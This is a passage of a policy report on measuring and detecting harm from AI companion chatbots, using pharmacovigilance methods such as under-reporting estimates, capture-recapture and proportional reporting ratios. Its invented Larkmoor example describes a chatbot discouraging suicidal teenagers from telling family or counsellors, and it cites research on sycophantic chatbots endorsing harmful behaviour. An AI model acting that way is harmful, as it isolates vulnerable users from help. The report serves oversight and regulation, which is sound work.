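To measure under-reporting, researchers need a more thorough count to compare with the reports. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers monitored patients closely, then checked how many of the reactions had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

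Doctors often fail to report even serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 episodes were reported to the national scheme.

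Results for vaccines vary even more. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, used the Vaccine Safety Datalink as the thorough count. They divided the rate at which people reported an event to VAERS by the rate at which it appeared in the Datalink's medical records. The figures for polio, intussusception and rash come from earlier studies that they cite:

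| Event | Vaccine | Share of cases that reached VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 2009 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Polio caused by the vaccine | Oral polio | 68% |
| Intussusception | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) | 2009 pandemic flu | 15–55% |
| Anaphylaxis | Six other vaccines | 13–27% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% |
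| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |

Some of these figures are unreliable. The paper also gives 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after human papillomavirus vaccination, but the Datalink had found only one case in 2.8 million doses, and a second case would have halved the figure.

It makes sense that polio is reported more often than a rash after vaccination. Polio is grave, a laboratory can confirm it, and doctors already know that the oral vaccine can cause it. A rash is mild and has dozens of possible causes. Dependency on a chatbot can be far more damaging than a rash, but its reporting rate is probably low too, because it is just as hard to attribute to one cause and no laboratory can test for it.

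An office should not estimate total cases by applying an under-reporting rate from medicine to its own reports. If it receives 100 reports, there are about 560 cases if 82% go unreported and 5,000 if 98% do, and half of the studies in the review fell outside that range. One state also cannot use another's rate. According to the National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997), an FDA study found that reporting rates to VAERS varied substantially between states.

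### Why people do not report

The MHRA's focus groups were part of a larger study of this question, which the research firm Woodnewton carried out for the agency and for NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the National Health Service. The MHRA published the study in November 2025. It covers digital mental health products in general rather than companions, but several participants mentioned people who used ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend.

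Woodnewton spoke to 200 people. It ran 24 focus groups, most of them online and about 90 minutes long, with 131 adults, and six shorter groups with 39 teenagers aged 13 to 17. It also interviewed 30 professionals, including GPs, social workers, mental health nurses and school staff. Of the adults, 93 had a diagnosed mental health condition and another 36 believed they had one. Moderators worked from a list of topics, which the researchers changed twice as new issues came up. Moderators also showed participants examples of products and let them raise points of their own. The researchers then sorted what people said into themes.

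This kind of study can identify people's reasons, but not how common each one is. Most participants also described what they would do in an imagined situation, and the researchers noticed a gap between what participants said and what they had done. A majority knew of GambleAware, a British charity for people with gambling problems, and many suggested it as a model for a helpline, but none said they had used it.

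The researchers assumed that a person has to get through four stages before reporting:

1. Understand that the product could cause an adverse event.
2. Recognise that it may be happening to a particular person.
3. Know that there is a way to report it.
4. Feel confident and motivated enough to do so.

**Understanding.** Most participants thought mental health apps were low-risk and might help a little. Professionals mostly agreed, and one GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems." But participants worried that AI might cut people off from reality or repeat their negative thoughts back to them, so this stage may be less of an obstacle for AI companions.

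**Recognition.** Participants expected harm to be very hard to notice in themselves. Mental health goes up and down anyway, and someone may be taking medication, seeing a therapist and quarrelling at work in the same month. Participants thought a person caught in a feedback loop with an AI would be especially unlikely to notice harm. They trusted health professionals to notice it instead, but the professionals had seen few or no cases, and many had never thought to look.

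Evidence from Finland suggests that recognizing harm is a problem in medicine too. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, and 43 of the 55 who had never reported a reaction indicated that they had never noticed one. The true number may be lower, since some may have found that easier to say than that they hadn't bothered to report.

Relatives can miss the harm as well. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first attributed this to her job search. Families can report a chatbot only if they know the person used it, and in a case like this they may find out only after the death, or never.

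**Knowledge.** In unpublished research from 2024, Woodnewton found that 14% of the British public felt they knew a little or a lot about the Yellow Card scheme. Most of the health professionals in the later study knew of the scheme, but nobody thought of using it for an app until the interviewer raised the idea.

The study contradicts itself on how much not knowing how to report deters people. An early chapter concludes that it is not a major barrier, because people felt sure they could find out how with a search. But the conclusions list "they would not know how" among the main reasons for not reporting. Perhaps both are true of different people, since someone who is only half inclined to complain will not go looking for a form that a furious parent would find.

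**Motivation.** Participants most commonly responded to a bad app by deleting it and doing nothing else. Many said that if a fitness app's wrong advice seriously injured their back, they would blame themselves for misusing the app or for trusting it. One said that with a free app "you just don't feel like you're entitled to anything". Others doubted that a regulator could do anything to a foreign company. The researchers linked self-blame to low self-esteem, social class and discrimination, so the people who don't report harm may disproportionately be those with the least power to complain in other ways.

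People who report to the Yellow Card scheme get no treatment or compensation for doing so. The researchers compare reporting to giving blood, which is a lot to ask of someone who is unwell. The teenagers thought they would report harm only if it were very significant, and most of those who had been harmed on social media had kept using the same apps.

Companion users probably differ from these participants in how they feel about deleting or reporting an app. Deleting a meditation app is easy, but deleting a companion may feel like a bereavement, and reporting it may feel like a betrayal. Some users may therefore keep using a harmful companion without reporting it.

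### The stages as a chain

The stages multiply, so several moderate losses can leave very few reports. Suppose that 1,000 people in a state come to harm in a year, and combine the first two stages into one. In this invented example, 40% recognise the harm, 20% of those know of the form, and 30% of those use it:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 24 reports

If an advertising campaign doubles the share who know of the form to 40%, the office receives 48 reports. Doubling either of the other shares would have the same effect, but they have less room to grow:

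| Change | Reports |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Everyone recognises the harm | 60 |
| Everyone who knows of the form uses it | 80 |
| Everyone who recognises the harm knows of the form | 120 |

An office would never come close to the results in the last three rows, but they suggest where to spend money first, which in this example is on raising awareness.

The calculation also assumes that people who learn about the form from the campaign are as motivated to use it as those who found it on their own, who probably cared more. If only 15% of the newly informed people used it, the campaign would add 12 reports instead of 24. Even a very good campaign would add no reports from the 600 people who do not connect their trouble with a chatbot.

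Someone else can go through the stages on their behalf. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 see clinicians who routinely ask about chatbots, and that these clinicians recognise the harm in 60% of them and report half of those cases. That makes 45 reports, some of them about people who have also reported for themselves. Routinely asking about chatbots in clinics could therefore bring in more reports than doubling public awareness, and many would concern people who would never have reported the harm themselves.

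### Estimating the total from two lists

A real office cannot see these shares because it doesn't hear from people who do not report. But it can estimate how many cases it is missing by comparing its reports with a second list. Suppose a state form receives 40 reports of delusions linked to chatbots in a year, clinics in the same state enter 60 such cases in a register, and eight people are on both lists.

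Of the 60 people in the clinic register, 8 also appear in the state's reports, or 13.3%. If the state hears about the same share of all cases, its 40 reports are 13.3% of the total:

40 × 60 / 8 = 300 cases

Together, the lists name 92 different people (40 + 60 − 8), so about 208 are on neither. Biologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to count animals that they catch, mark and release. Vaccine researchers also used a capture-recapture method in the 2001 study that produced the 47% figure for intussusception, as Miller and colleagues explain.

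With only eight people in common, the estimate is very rough. By chance, the overlap could have been 5 or 12, which would have given an estimate of 480 or 200. Matching errors matter just as much. If staff miss two of the eight matches because of misspelled names, the estimate rises to 400.

A more serious problem is that both lists may tend to catch the same people. Someone who spends a month in hospital is likely to enter the clinic register and also has a family with a strong reason to report. Someone with a milder delusion may do neither. In this invented state there are really 600 cases:

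| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| On the state's list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| In the clinic register | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Expected on both | 7.5 | 0.25 | About 8 |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula again gives about 300, which is half the true number. The eight shared cases make the state's coverage look better than it is, because nearly all of them are severe. Staff can reduce the error by estimating severe and mild cases separately, but here they would usually find no mild case on both lists, so they could not estimate the number of mild cases. It would be safer to publish the result as "probably at least 300".

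Clinics can create the same bias by handing out the state's form, since their patients then become more likely than anyone else to report. If patients instead assume that the clinic has already told the state, fewer of them will report, the overlap will shrink, and the estimate will be too high. The method also leaves out people who have no chance of appearing on either list, for example because they live alone and never see a doctor.

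### What OpenAI's figures can add

Companies can see signs of distress that nobody reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one group. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI's October 2025 percentages appear to be the latest it has published for all its users.

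These shares are useful for judging scale. In a hypothetical state with two million weekly users, they would mean 1,400 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 3,000 with signs of suicidal planning in a single week. If an office there had received only 18 complaints in a few months, as Pennsylvania had by May, it could not treat the low number as reassuring. Comparing reports with the shares can also reveal which types of harm are under-reported. If a form brings in many reports of suicidal crises and none of attachment, people may not realise that they can report attachment.

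But dividing the 18 complaints by 1,400 does not give a reporting rate, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Many of them would have been ill without it, and some may have got good advice from it. The figures are also weekly, and outsiders can't turn them into a yearly total because they don't know how many people were counted in more than one week.

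Measurement error is a particular problem with events this rare. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the worrying conversations, and it gives no error rate for the three estimates. For example, if 200 users in every million truly showed signs of psychosis, and the software found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag about 700 people per million, or 0.07%, and about 500 of those would be false alarms. The software can also miss people, particularly when the harm tends to emerge gradually, as dependency does. In May 2026 OpenAI described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle and spread across many messages.

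The figures would be much more useful if OpenAI published them regularly, by age group and model version, using one fixed definition. Analysts could then see whether a share jumped after an update. The company has warned that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. Outsiders could check the figures if they had access to the underlying data. The research organisation Transluce reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support. Transluce used it to make simulated conversations more realistic, not to count cases, but the arrangement suggests that companies can share such data without revealing names. States can also subpoena companies. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June as part of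 an investigation of user safety.

### Links inside apps

Woodnewton's participants agreed that a separate website would not be enough. A mental health nurse said that people who have to "go elsewhere and look for something" won't do it. Participants suggested four places for information about harm and how to report it:

- a short, plain notice when someone signs up
- a permanent report button, like those on dating apps
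- an occasional question about how things are going, which leads to the reporting scheme if the answer is very negative
- a prompt when the person's pattern of use looks worrying

Another suggestion was to ask people about harm when they cancel. This is a good idea because many people would rather leave than complain. A company can ask when someone ends a subscription or closes an account, but usually not when they only delete the app from their phone.

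No study seems to have tested whether any of these would increase reports of harm from companions. Professionals who work with teenagers warned that teenagers ignore pop-ups, and some adults thought that monitoring could worsen a user's paranoia. Many participants wanted complaints to go to the developer before any regulator, but then the developer would decide which ones the regulator saw. A state would do better to require a button in the app that opens the state's own form and fills in the app and model version.

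The report button in a companion app should be a fixed part of the screen. If users have to ask the chatbot how to report it, they depend on the product they are complaining about, which may discourage them from reporting. In the Larkmoor case, the chatbot Juno discouraged a boy from telling his mother.

Every company should also have to add the button on the same date. If only one does, its reports will rise and it will look more dangerous than its competitors. And the office needs enough staff to read the reports. If one user in 10,000 pressed the button each month, an app with five million users would produce 500 reports a month.

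### Prompts from clinicians and schools

Participants said they would tell a professional about a bad experience if that professional had recommended the app. Doctors rarely recommend AI companions, so patients are unlikely to raise the subject and clinicians will have to ask. A simple question would do, such as "Do you ever talk to a chatbot about how you're feeling?"

Professionals also need somewhere to send the answer. Those in the study mostly said they would tell a colleague or a manager, and some thought that would be enough. One thought she should also contact the company but admitted she would never find the time. Concerns about children were easier to handle, because schools and doctors already have a child protection procedure to follow. A state could add its reporting form to that procedure. This would also suit teenagers, who told Woodnewton they would go to a teacher first.

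Training might help too. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. That link does not prove that training would increase reports, since professionals who already care about drug safety may both learn more about reporting and report more.

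In January 2026, Britain's MHRA and its partners released online lessons on mental health apps that explain to professionals and the public how to report a concern, according to the agency's June update, *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)* (2026). The update does not say whether reports have increased.

Large-scale publicity may also increase reporting. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the CDC printed information about VAERS on vaccination cards, and each state had a coordinator who encouraged people to report. VAERS then captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the pandemic vaccine, compared with 13–27% for other vaccines. Miller and colleagues think the campaign might explain the difference. But the CDC also worked with neurologists to promote reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and VAERS still captured only about 15% of those cases among civilian men aged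 17 to 44.

Relatives and friends could receive a prompt too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one person whom the company may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Someone who gets this alert learns that a friend is in danger and that a chatbot is involved. A follow-up message a week or two later, once the emergency has passed, could mention the state's form. But an office should not count on these alerts. In October, Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's similar system for teenagers had not worked as parents would expect.

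### Feedback to reporters

Many people do not report because they expect nothing to happen. A personal reply may encourage someone to report again, but it cannot influence people who have never reported. They need to see published results, and participants noticed that the Yellow Card site gave no examples of what reports about digital products had led to. An office could put a few examples on the front page of its website, such as "Eleven people told us about this fault, and the company fixed it in March."

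The office must not exaggerate its influence. If it cannot make a company change anything, it should say so and describe what it did instead, such as warning schools or passing a case to the attorney general. Whether this feedback would bring in more reports is unknown. Twenty years ago, Hazell and Shakir called for research on what improves reporting. Feedback remains popular mainly because reporters ask for it.

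### Duties on companies

Vaccine manufacturers have to report every adverse event they learn of to VAERS, as *Death and Disability Reported with Cases of Vaccine Anaphylaxis* explains. A similar duty on chatbot companies would capture complaints from people who contact customer service but never think of contacting the government.

The difficulty is deciding what "comes to their attention" means for a company that stores every conversation. If it included everything the software flags, OpenAI's figures imply more than a million cases a week worldwide, and even one in a thousand of those would overwhelm a state office. OpenAI's own staff may already be struggling. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Passing private conversations to the government without the user's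 consent would also scare people away from seeking help.

A narrower duty would be more practical. It could cover complaints from users, relatives or lawyers about serious harm, and cases where an employee has read a conversation and concluded that someone was probably seriously harmed. The company should forward each complaint in the person's own words, with contact details if they agree, because drug companies' reports have tended to have more gaps than reports made directly by the public.

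If companies must report only what their employees have read, they still have an incentive to read less so that they have less to report. A law could address this by setting a minimum amount of human review and letting the state inspect a sample of the complaints that a company decided not to forward.

The best hint that mandatory reporting works comes from the American military, which has its own policy on reporting to VAERS. After the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, VAERS captured about 55% of Guillain-Barré cases among servicemen aged 17 to 44, compared with 15% among civilian men of the same age. These figures rest on only five military reports and eight civilian ones, so chance may account for part of the gap. The military can also order its own clinics to report, whereas a state would have to catch companies that break the rule.

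### Testing outreach

An office can test some of these remedies itself. It could send the form and a short briefing to schools in a random half of its counties in September and to the remaining schools in January, then compare the number of autumn reports from each half. Harm is unlikely to differ much between two random halves of a state, so a large difference in reports would probably come from the briefing.

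An office that receives 24 reports a year would expect only about four from each half between September and December, which is too few to detect even a doubling. If ten similar states ran the same test together, they would expect about 40 from each half, and a doubling to 80 would be easy to detect.

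## Finding patterns in the reports

Once staff have coded and checked a year of reports, journalists and legislators will ask which app is the most dangerous. The reports can't answer that, because apps differ in their number of users and in how willing those users are to report (N and q in the formula R = N × p × q). Hours of use matter too. In this invented example, two apps have 20 serious reports each:

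| | App V | App W |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Average use | 2 hours a day | 15 minutes a day |
| Total use | 200,000 hours a day | 100,000 hours a day |
| Reports per 100,000 users | 20 | 5 |
| Reports per 100,000 daily hours | 10 | 20 |

App V has four times as many reports per user as App W, but App W has twice as many per hour of conversation. A parent deciding whether to allow an app would care more about the rate per user, while a tester judging the quality of its replies would care more about the rate per hour. Both rates would mislead if one app's users were more willing to report than the other's.

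Most offices won't have these figures. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of transparency among AI developers, in which developers scored worst, at 15% on average, on disclosing how people use their models and with what effects. Even the number of companion products is uncertain. A fiscal analysis of California's 2026 bill *SB 1119* gives an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly.

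### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a method that doesn't need the number of users. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse*, used Yellow Card data to develop the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It is a measure of disproportionality, which means that it compares how often an event appears in reports on one product with how often it appears in reports on others. Here is an invented example:

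| | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App X | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All other apps | 36 | 324 | 360 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

PRR = (12/40) / (36/360) = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

If App X had twice as many users, and they came to harm and reported it at the same rates, it would have 24 self-harm reports out of 80 and the ratio would still be 3. The number of users therefore doesn't affect the ratio. Neither does users' willingness to report, as long as they are equally willing to report every kind of harm.

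A high ratio can also arise by luck, so analysts add a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from what they would expect if App X had the same mix of reports as the whole database. Self-harm makes up 48 of all 400 reports, or 12%, so they would expect 4.8 of App X's 40 reports to concern it. Doing the same for the other three cells gives

χ² = (12 − 4.8)²/4.8 + (28 − 35.2)²/35.2 + (36 − 43.2)²/43.2 + (324 − 316.8)²/316.8 ≈ 13.6

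Analysts commonly flag a product and an event when the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4, and there are at least three reports, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). They calculate chi-squared with Yates's correction, which is more cautious with small counts. The correction lowers App X's result to 11.8, but it still passes easily. An app with three self-harm reports out of ten would also have a PRR of 3, but it would fail because its corrected chi-squared would be only about 2.3.

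A pattern that passes the thresholds becomes a statistical flag, which staff use to decide where to look. It becomes a signal only if people who have read the reports think it deserves investigation. Neither a flag nor a signal measures risk, although researchers often treat them as if they do. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published drug studies that used these methods. Many of the studies overstated the evidence that a drug caused harm or compared the safety of drugs when they shouldn't have.

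The PRR can rise when a product gets safer. Suppose 20 of App X's 28 other reports concern sexual messages to children, and the company fixes the fault. The next year App X again has 12 self-harm reports, but out of 20 reports instead of 40. Its PRR doubles to 6, though no more of its users have harmed themselves.

A widely reported product can also hide a problem in another one. Suppose 10 of App Y's 50 reports are about self-harm. The rest of the database consists of 200 reports on one popular chatbot, 100 of them about self-harm, and 150 reports on small apps, 15 of them about self-harm. Compared with everything else, App Y has a PRR of about 0.6 and looks unusually safe. Without the popular chatbot, its PRR is 2. This effect, called masking, is a danger here because ChatGPT accounted for more than two-thirds of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Staff should run the comparison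 both with and without the most reported product.

The reports an app receives also depend on who uses it. If a company markets its companion to people with depression, self-harm will probably make up a large share of its reports whatever the chatbot writes. If the form asks why people use the app, staff can compare it with others used for the same reason. But Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database, because a narrow comparison can hide a problem that all the similar products share.

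Making many comparisons also produces false flags. An office that checks 20 apps for ten harms makes 200 comparisons. Even if no app differed from the others, four or five of those comparisons could show an excess with a chi-squared of 4 or more by chance, though the other two thresholds would remove some of them.

### What publicity does to the numbers

Suppose a television programme covers a boy who harmed himself after using App X, and 30 more self-harm reports on App X arrive over the next month. It now has 42 out of 70:

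PRR = (42/70) / (36/360) = 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

The ratio has doubled and chi-squared has risen to about 99, but the app hasn't changed. The higher chi-squared is not stronger evidence, because the test only helps to rule out chance and the extra reports did not arrive by chance.

Something similar happened in New Zealand with the antidepressant venlafaxine. In 2017 the country's drug-funding agency, Pharmac, moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version, which it described as pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that reached the national monitoring centre. There were six a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month around the time of three newspaper stories, and 79 a month while four television items ran between September and December 2018. Reports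 of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Side-effect reports averaged six a month across August 2018, before the television coverage, and the first three months of 2019, after it.

The reports also became news when the second television item announced that more than 200 people had reported reactions. This presumably encouraged others to report. During an earlier scare in New Zealand, over a thyroid medicine whose appearance had changed, reports rose by 1,866% after the first television story.

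MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel worse or blame the medicine for ordinary symptoms. Their data can't rule out the simpler explanation that some of the increase came from patients who already had these symptoms and learned from television that they could report them. That explanation is quite plausible for AI companions. A mother who sees a programme about App X may look through her son's phone for the first time and find something alarming that was there all along. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent research suggests publicity matters less for detecting signals than previously thought, so an office shouldn't dismiss a burst of reports just because it followed a news story.

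Several checks can help staff interpret one:

- Calculate the ratio using only the reports that arrived before the story. For App X it was already 3, which was enough for a flag.
- Look at when the events happened. Events from before the broadcast are old cases that it brought to light.
- Look for details that the story left out. If five reporters independently describe the same odd reply, and no journalist has mentioned it, publicity is a poor explanation.
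- See whether reports of other harms rose too. In New Zealand, reports of dizziness went from 0.2 to 7 a month although the television items hadn't mentioned it, which suggests that people had become readier to report in general.

The form could also ask how the reporter heard about the office. Staff should keep a diary of lawsuits, their own outreach campaigns and news stories, including stories about rival apps, because publicity about one product can increase reports about others. After the maker of the statin cerivastatin withdrew it over muscle damage, reports of the same damage rose for other statins.

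### Working with few reports

A state that receives dozens of reports a year will rarely have much use for a PRR. Cutroneo and colleagues treat a database of 500 reports as small, and Pennsylvania's form had brought in 18 complaints by May. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX*, a presentation on how to handle signals, recommends statistics for large databases and reading the individual reports for small ones, and the agency itself does both.

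At this scale two people can read every narrative, discuss the new ones once a month, and still have time to reread the old ones. They should agree in advance on a few events that warrant a review after one well-documented report. Drug regulators keep similar lists of serious conditions that are rare but often caused by medicines, so that a single case gets attention. A companion giving a child instructions for suicide belongs on the list, because one genuine chat log is enough to show that the product has a fault, without a statistical test.

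Most patterns will be less obvious, and a case series can bring them out. This is a set of similar cases that staff describe side by side. In the invented Larkmoor case, the log showed that the character Juno had discouraged the boy from telling his mother that he wanted to hurt himself. Staff then search the other Larkmoor reports for conversations in which a user planned to tell someone about a crisis:

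| Age | Character | Date | Chatbot's reply | Coded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Juno | 12 February | Urged her to call her sister | Panic attack |
| 15 | Juno | 3 May | Her father wouldn't understand | Ran away from home |
| 16 | Juno | 10 May | His mother would only take his phone away | Self-harm |
| 19 | Marlow | 16 May | His friends were tired of hearing about it | Insomnia |
| 14 | Made by the user | 21 May | A counsellor would make things worse | Missed school |

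A count of effects would have missed this pattern, because all five effects are different. The four discouraging replies came from three characters, so the instructions for Juno can't fully explain them. All four came after Larkmoor Labs updated its model on 28 April, while the reply in the one earlier conversation was encouraging. That is good reason to suspect the update, though one earlier conversation is not much to compare with.

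Staff should write down what counts as a matching case before they search, and include the cases that don't fit their theory. Otherwise they will tend to remember the alarming replies and overlook the counterexamples, as a worried parent does when choosing screenshots.

Other states may have more cases, and states already act together sometimes. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote jointly to major AI companies about sycophantic and delusional output, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). Adam's Law, a child safety law the governor signed in September, requires California's attorney general to open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots by 1 January 2028. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This channel could easily become the largest source of such reports, so other states have good reason to agree with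 California on common questions before it opens.

Pooled data should show which state each report came from, and staff should link duplicates before counting. If reports on Larkmoor rise in one state during the week of a local news story, publicity is the likely cause. The product is a more likely cause if reports rise in ten states after an update that nobody has written about.

### Changes after an update

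Even a small office can watch for a jump after a product changes. Suppose that serious events involving Larkmoor have averaged two a month for a long time, and then seven occur in May. If events happen independently, the chance of seven or more in an ordinary month is

P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045

If nothing has changed, each monthly check has about a one in 220 chance of producing a result this unusual. An office that watches 20 such apps makes 240 of these checks a year, so it should expect about one result like this by chance. The May figure is more persuasive if staff had already noted the 28 April update and planned to check the month after it.

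Staff should count events by the date they happened, not the date they were reported. The median patient in the British Yellow Card study waited 104 days to report, so many of the reports that arrive in May will concern the winter. Counts for the latest months will therefore always be too low at first, and staff should wait for late reports before concluding that a fix has worked.

Companies don't always announce their updates, and the new California law will only partly solve this, so an office will still have to ask companies for a list. From July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion must document a risk assessment before releasing a "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. It doesn't have to send the assessment to the state. The attorney general can obtain the reports of independent safety audits for cause,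 but the first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### Crisis referral counts and other outside data

California will soon publish one kind of data from the companies themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that operate companion chatbots to show users a referral to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Beginning on 1 July 2027, each company must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year:

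- how many of these referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from producing replies about suicide

The office must post data from the reports on its website. The first ones should cover 2026.

It will be tempting to rank companies by their referral counts, but a high count can mean a troubled user base, a sensitive detector or simply a popular app. In this invented example, the two apps have equally troubled users:

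| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that the software detects | 90% | 50% |
| Average referrals per detected user | 1 | 6 |
| Referrals in the annual report | 1,800 | 6,000 |

App B misses half of the users in danger, but it reports more than three times as many messages as App A because it shows the same message repeatedly to the users it does detect. Readers could take the higher count to mean that App B is more harmful or that it takes better care of its users. A company whose software detected nobody would report zero, however many of its users were in danger.

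Under the law, the reports "shall include only" the listed items, so they won't contain the number of users. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't prescribe a method, and each company can set its own threshold. The law also doesn't specify whether to count only referrals shown to Californians. It is also unclear which products the figures will cover. The Assembly committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, and if they report, their size would make every specialised app look harmless by comparison.

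An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful data. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 243*, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have measured the chatbot's behaviour, whereas the enacted law counts only the company's responses to what users write.

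The referral counts may still help with one company at a time. If Larkmoor's referrals tripled in a year while its user numbers and detection method stayed the same, staff would have good reason to ask why, and would have to get the missing details from the company. Oduro recommends that states require reports on how often a system detects a crisis, how often it misses one or raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to hand a user over to a person. Error rates in particular would make the counts much easier to interpret. Monthly numbers of users and hours of use, broken down by state, age group and model version, would help an office even more in finding patterns.

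From July 2027, Adam's Law adds another source of reports by requiring companies that allow child users to let third parties report child safety incidents directly to them. A state could ask a company how many of these reports match the state's own cases, to learn whether those cases are isolated or a small part of a larger problem.

### From a signal to a decision

If the office decides that Larkmoor's discouraging replies are a signal, it could follow much the same steps as European drug regulators and also test the chatbot. The regulators first validate a signal (check that it is new and that the reports support it), then confirm it, decide how urgent it is, assess the evidence, recommend an action and share what they have learned.

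Someone who wasn't involved in finding the pattern reviews it by rereading the reports, checking how strongly each one points to the product, and looking for published research and similar cases in other states. A clinician should take part. How urgent the pattern is depends on how serious the harm is, how many people use the product, whether they include children, and whether the fault is still present.

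**Questions to the company.** Staff send a short list of specific questions with a deadline, because a vague question such as "Is your product safe?" will get a promotional answer. For Larkmoor they would ask what changed on 28 April, how many users received the update, whether anyone else has complained, and how often characters have discouraged users from seeking help since then. The answers will soon matter legally in California, where from July 2027 companies that allow child users must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. If Larkmoor operated there, the attorney general would want to know about the signal early.

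**Controlled tests.** Reproducing one reported conversation can show that a fault is possible. To find out whether the update caused it, testers need to run the same conversations on the old and new versions and change nothing else. Suppose they run 300 conversations on each version, in which a simulated teenager says he plans to tell his mother about his suicidal thoughts. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each reply judge that the old one discouraged him from telling her in 3 conversations and the new one in 18. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Usually only the company can supply the old version, so the office may have to supervise tests on the company's systems.

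Tests of this kind measure only what a chatbot writes, but researchers can sometimes also study its effects on people. The Assembly committee describes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that compared chatbots' answers with those of people recruited online. On average, the chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than the people did. In the same study, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants less willing to repair a quarrel.

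An experiment on severe harm would be unethical, but researchers could run a study with a comparison group. They could ask teenagers in hospital after self-harm, and teenagers in hospital with broken bones, whether they had used Larkmoor. Unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek out a companion, so a difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. Comparing Larkmoor's users with those of another companion app would reduce this problem.

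The company may already hold better evidence. Many software companies release an update to a random group of users first, which makes the release an experiment. Suppose Larkmoor Labs gave the new model to 50,000 users a week before the other 450,000. That week, its software detected a suicidal crisis in 60 of the early group (0.12%) and 360 of the rest (0.08%). Because the company chose the early group at random, loneliness and exams can't easily explain the difference. But staff would need to know whether the update had also made the detector more sensitive, because that would produce the same numbers. An attorney general could demand these records even if the company never analysed them.

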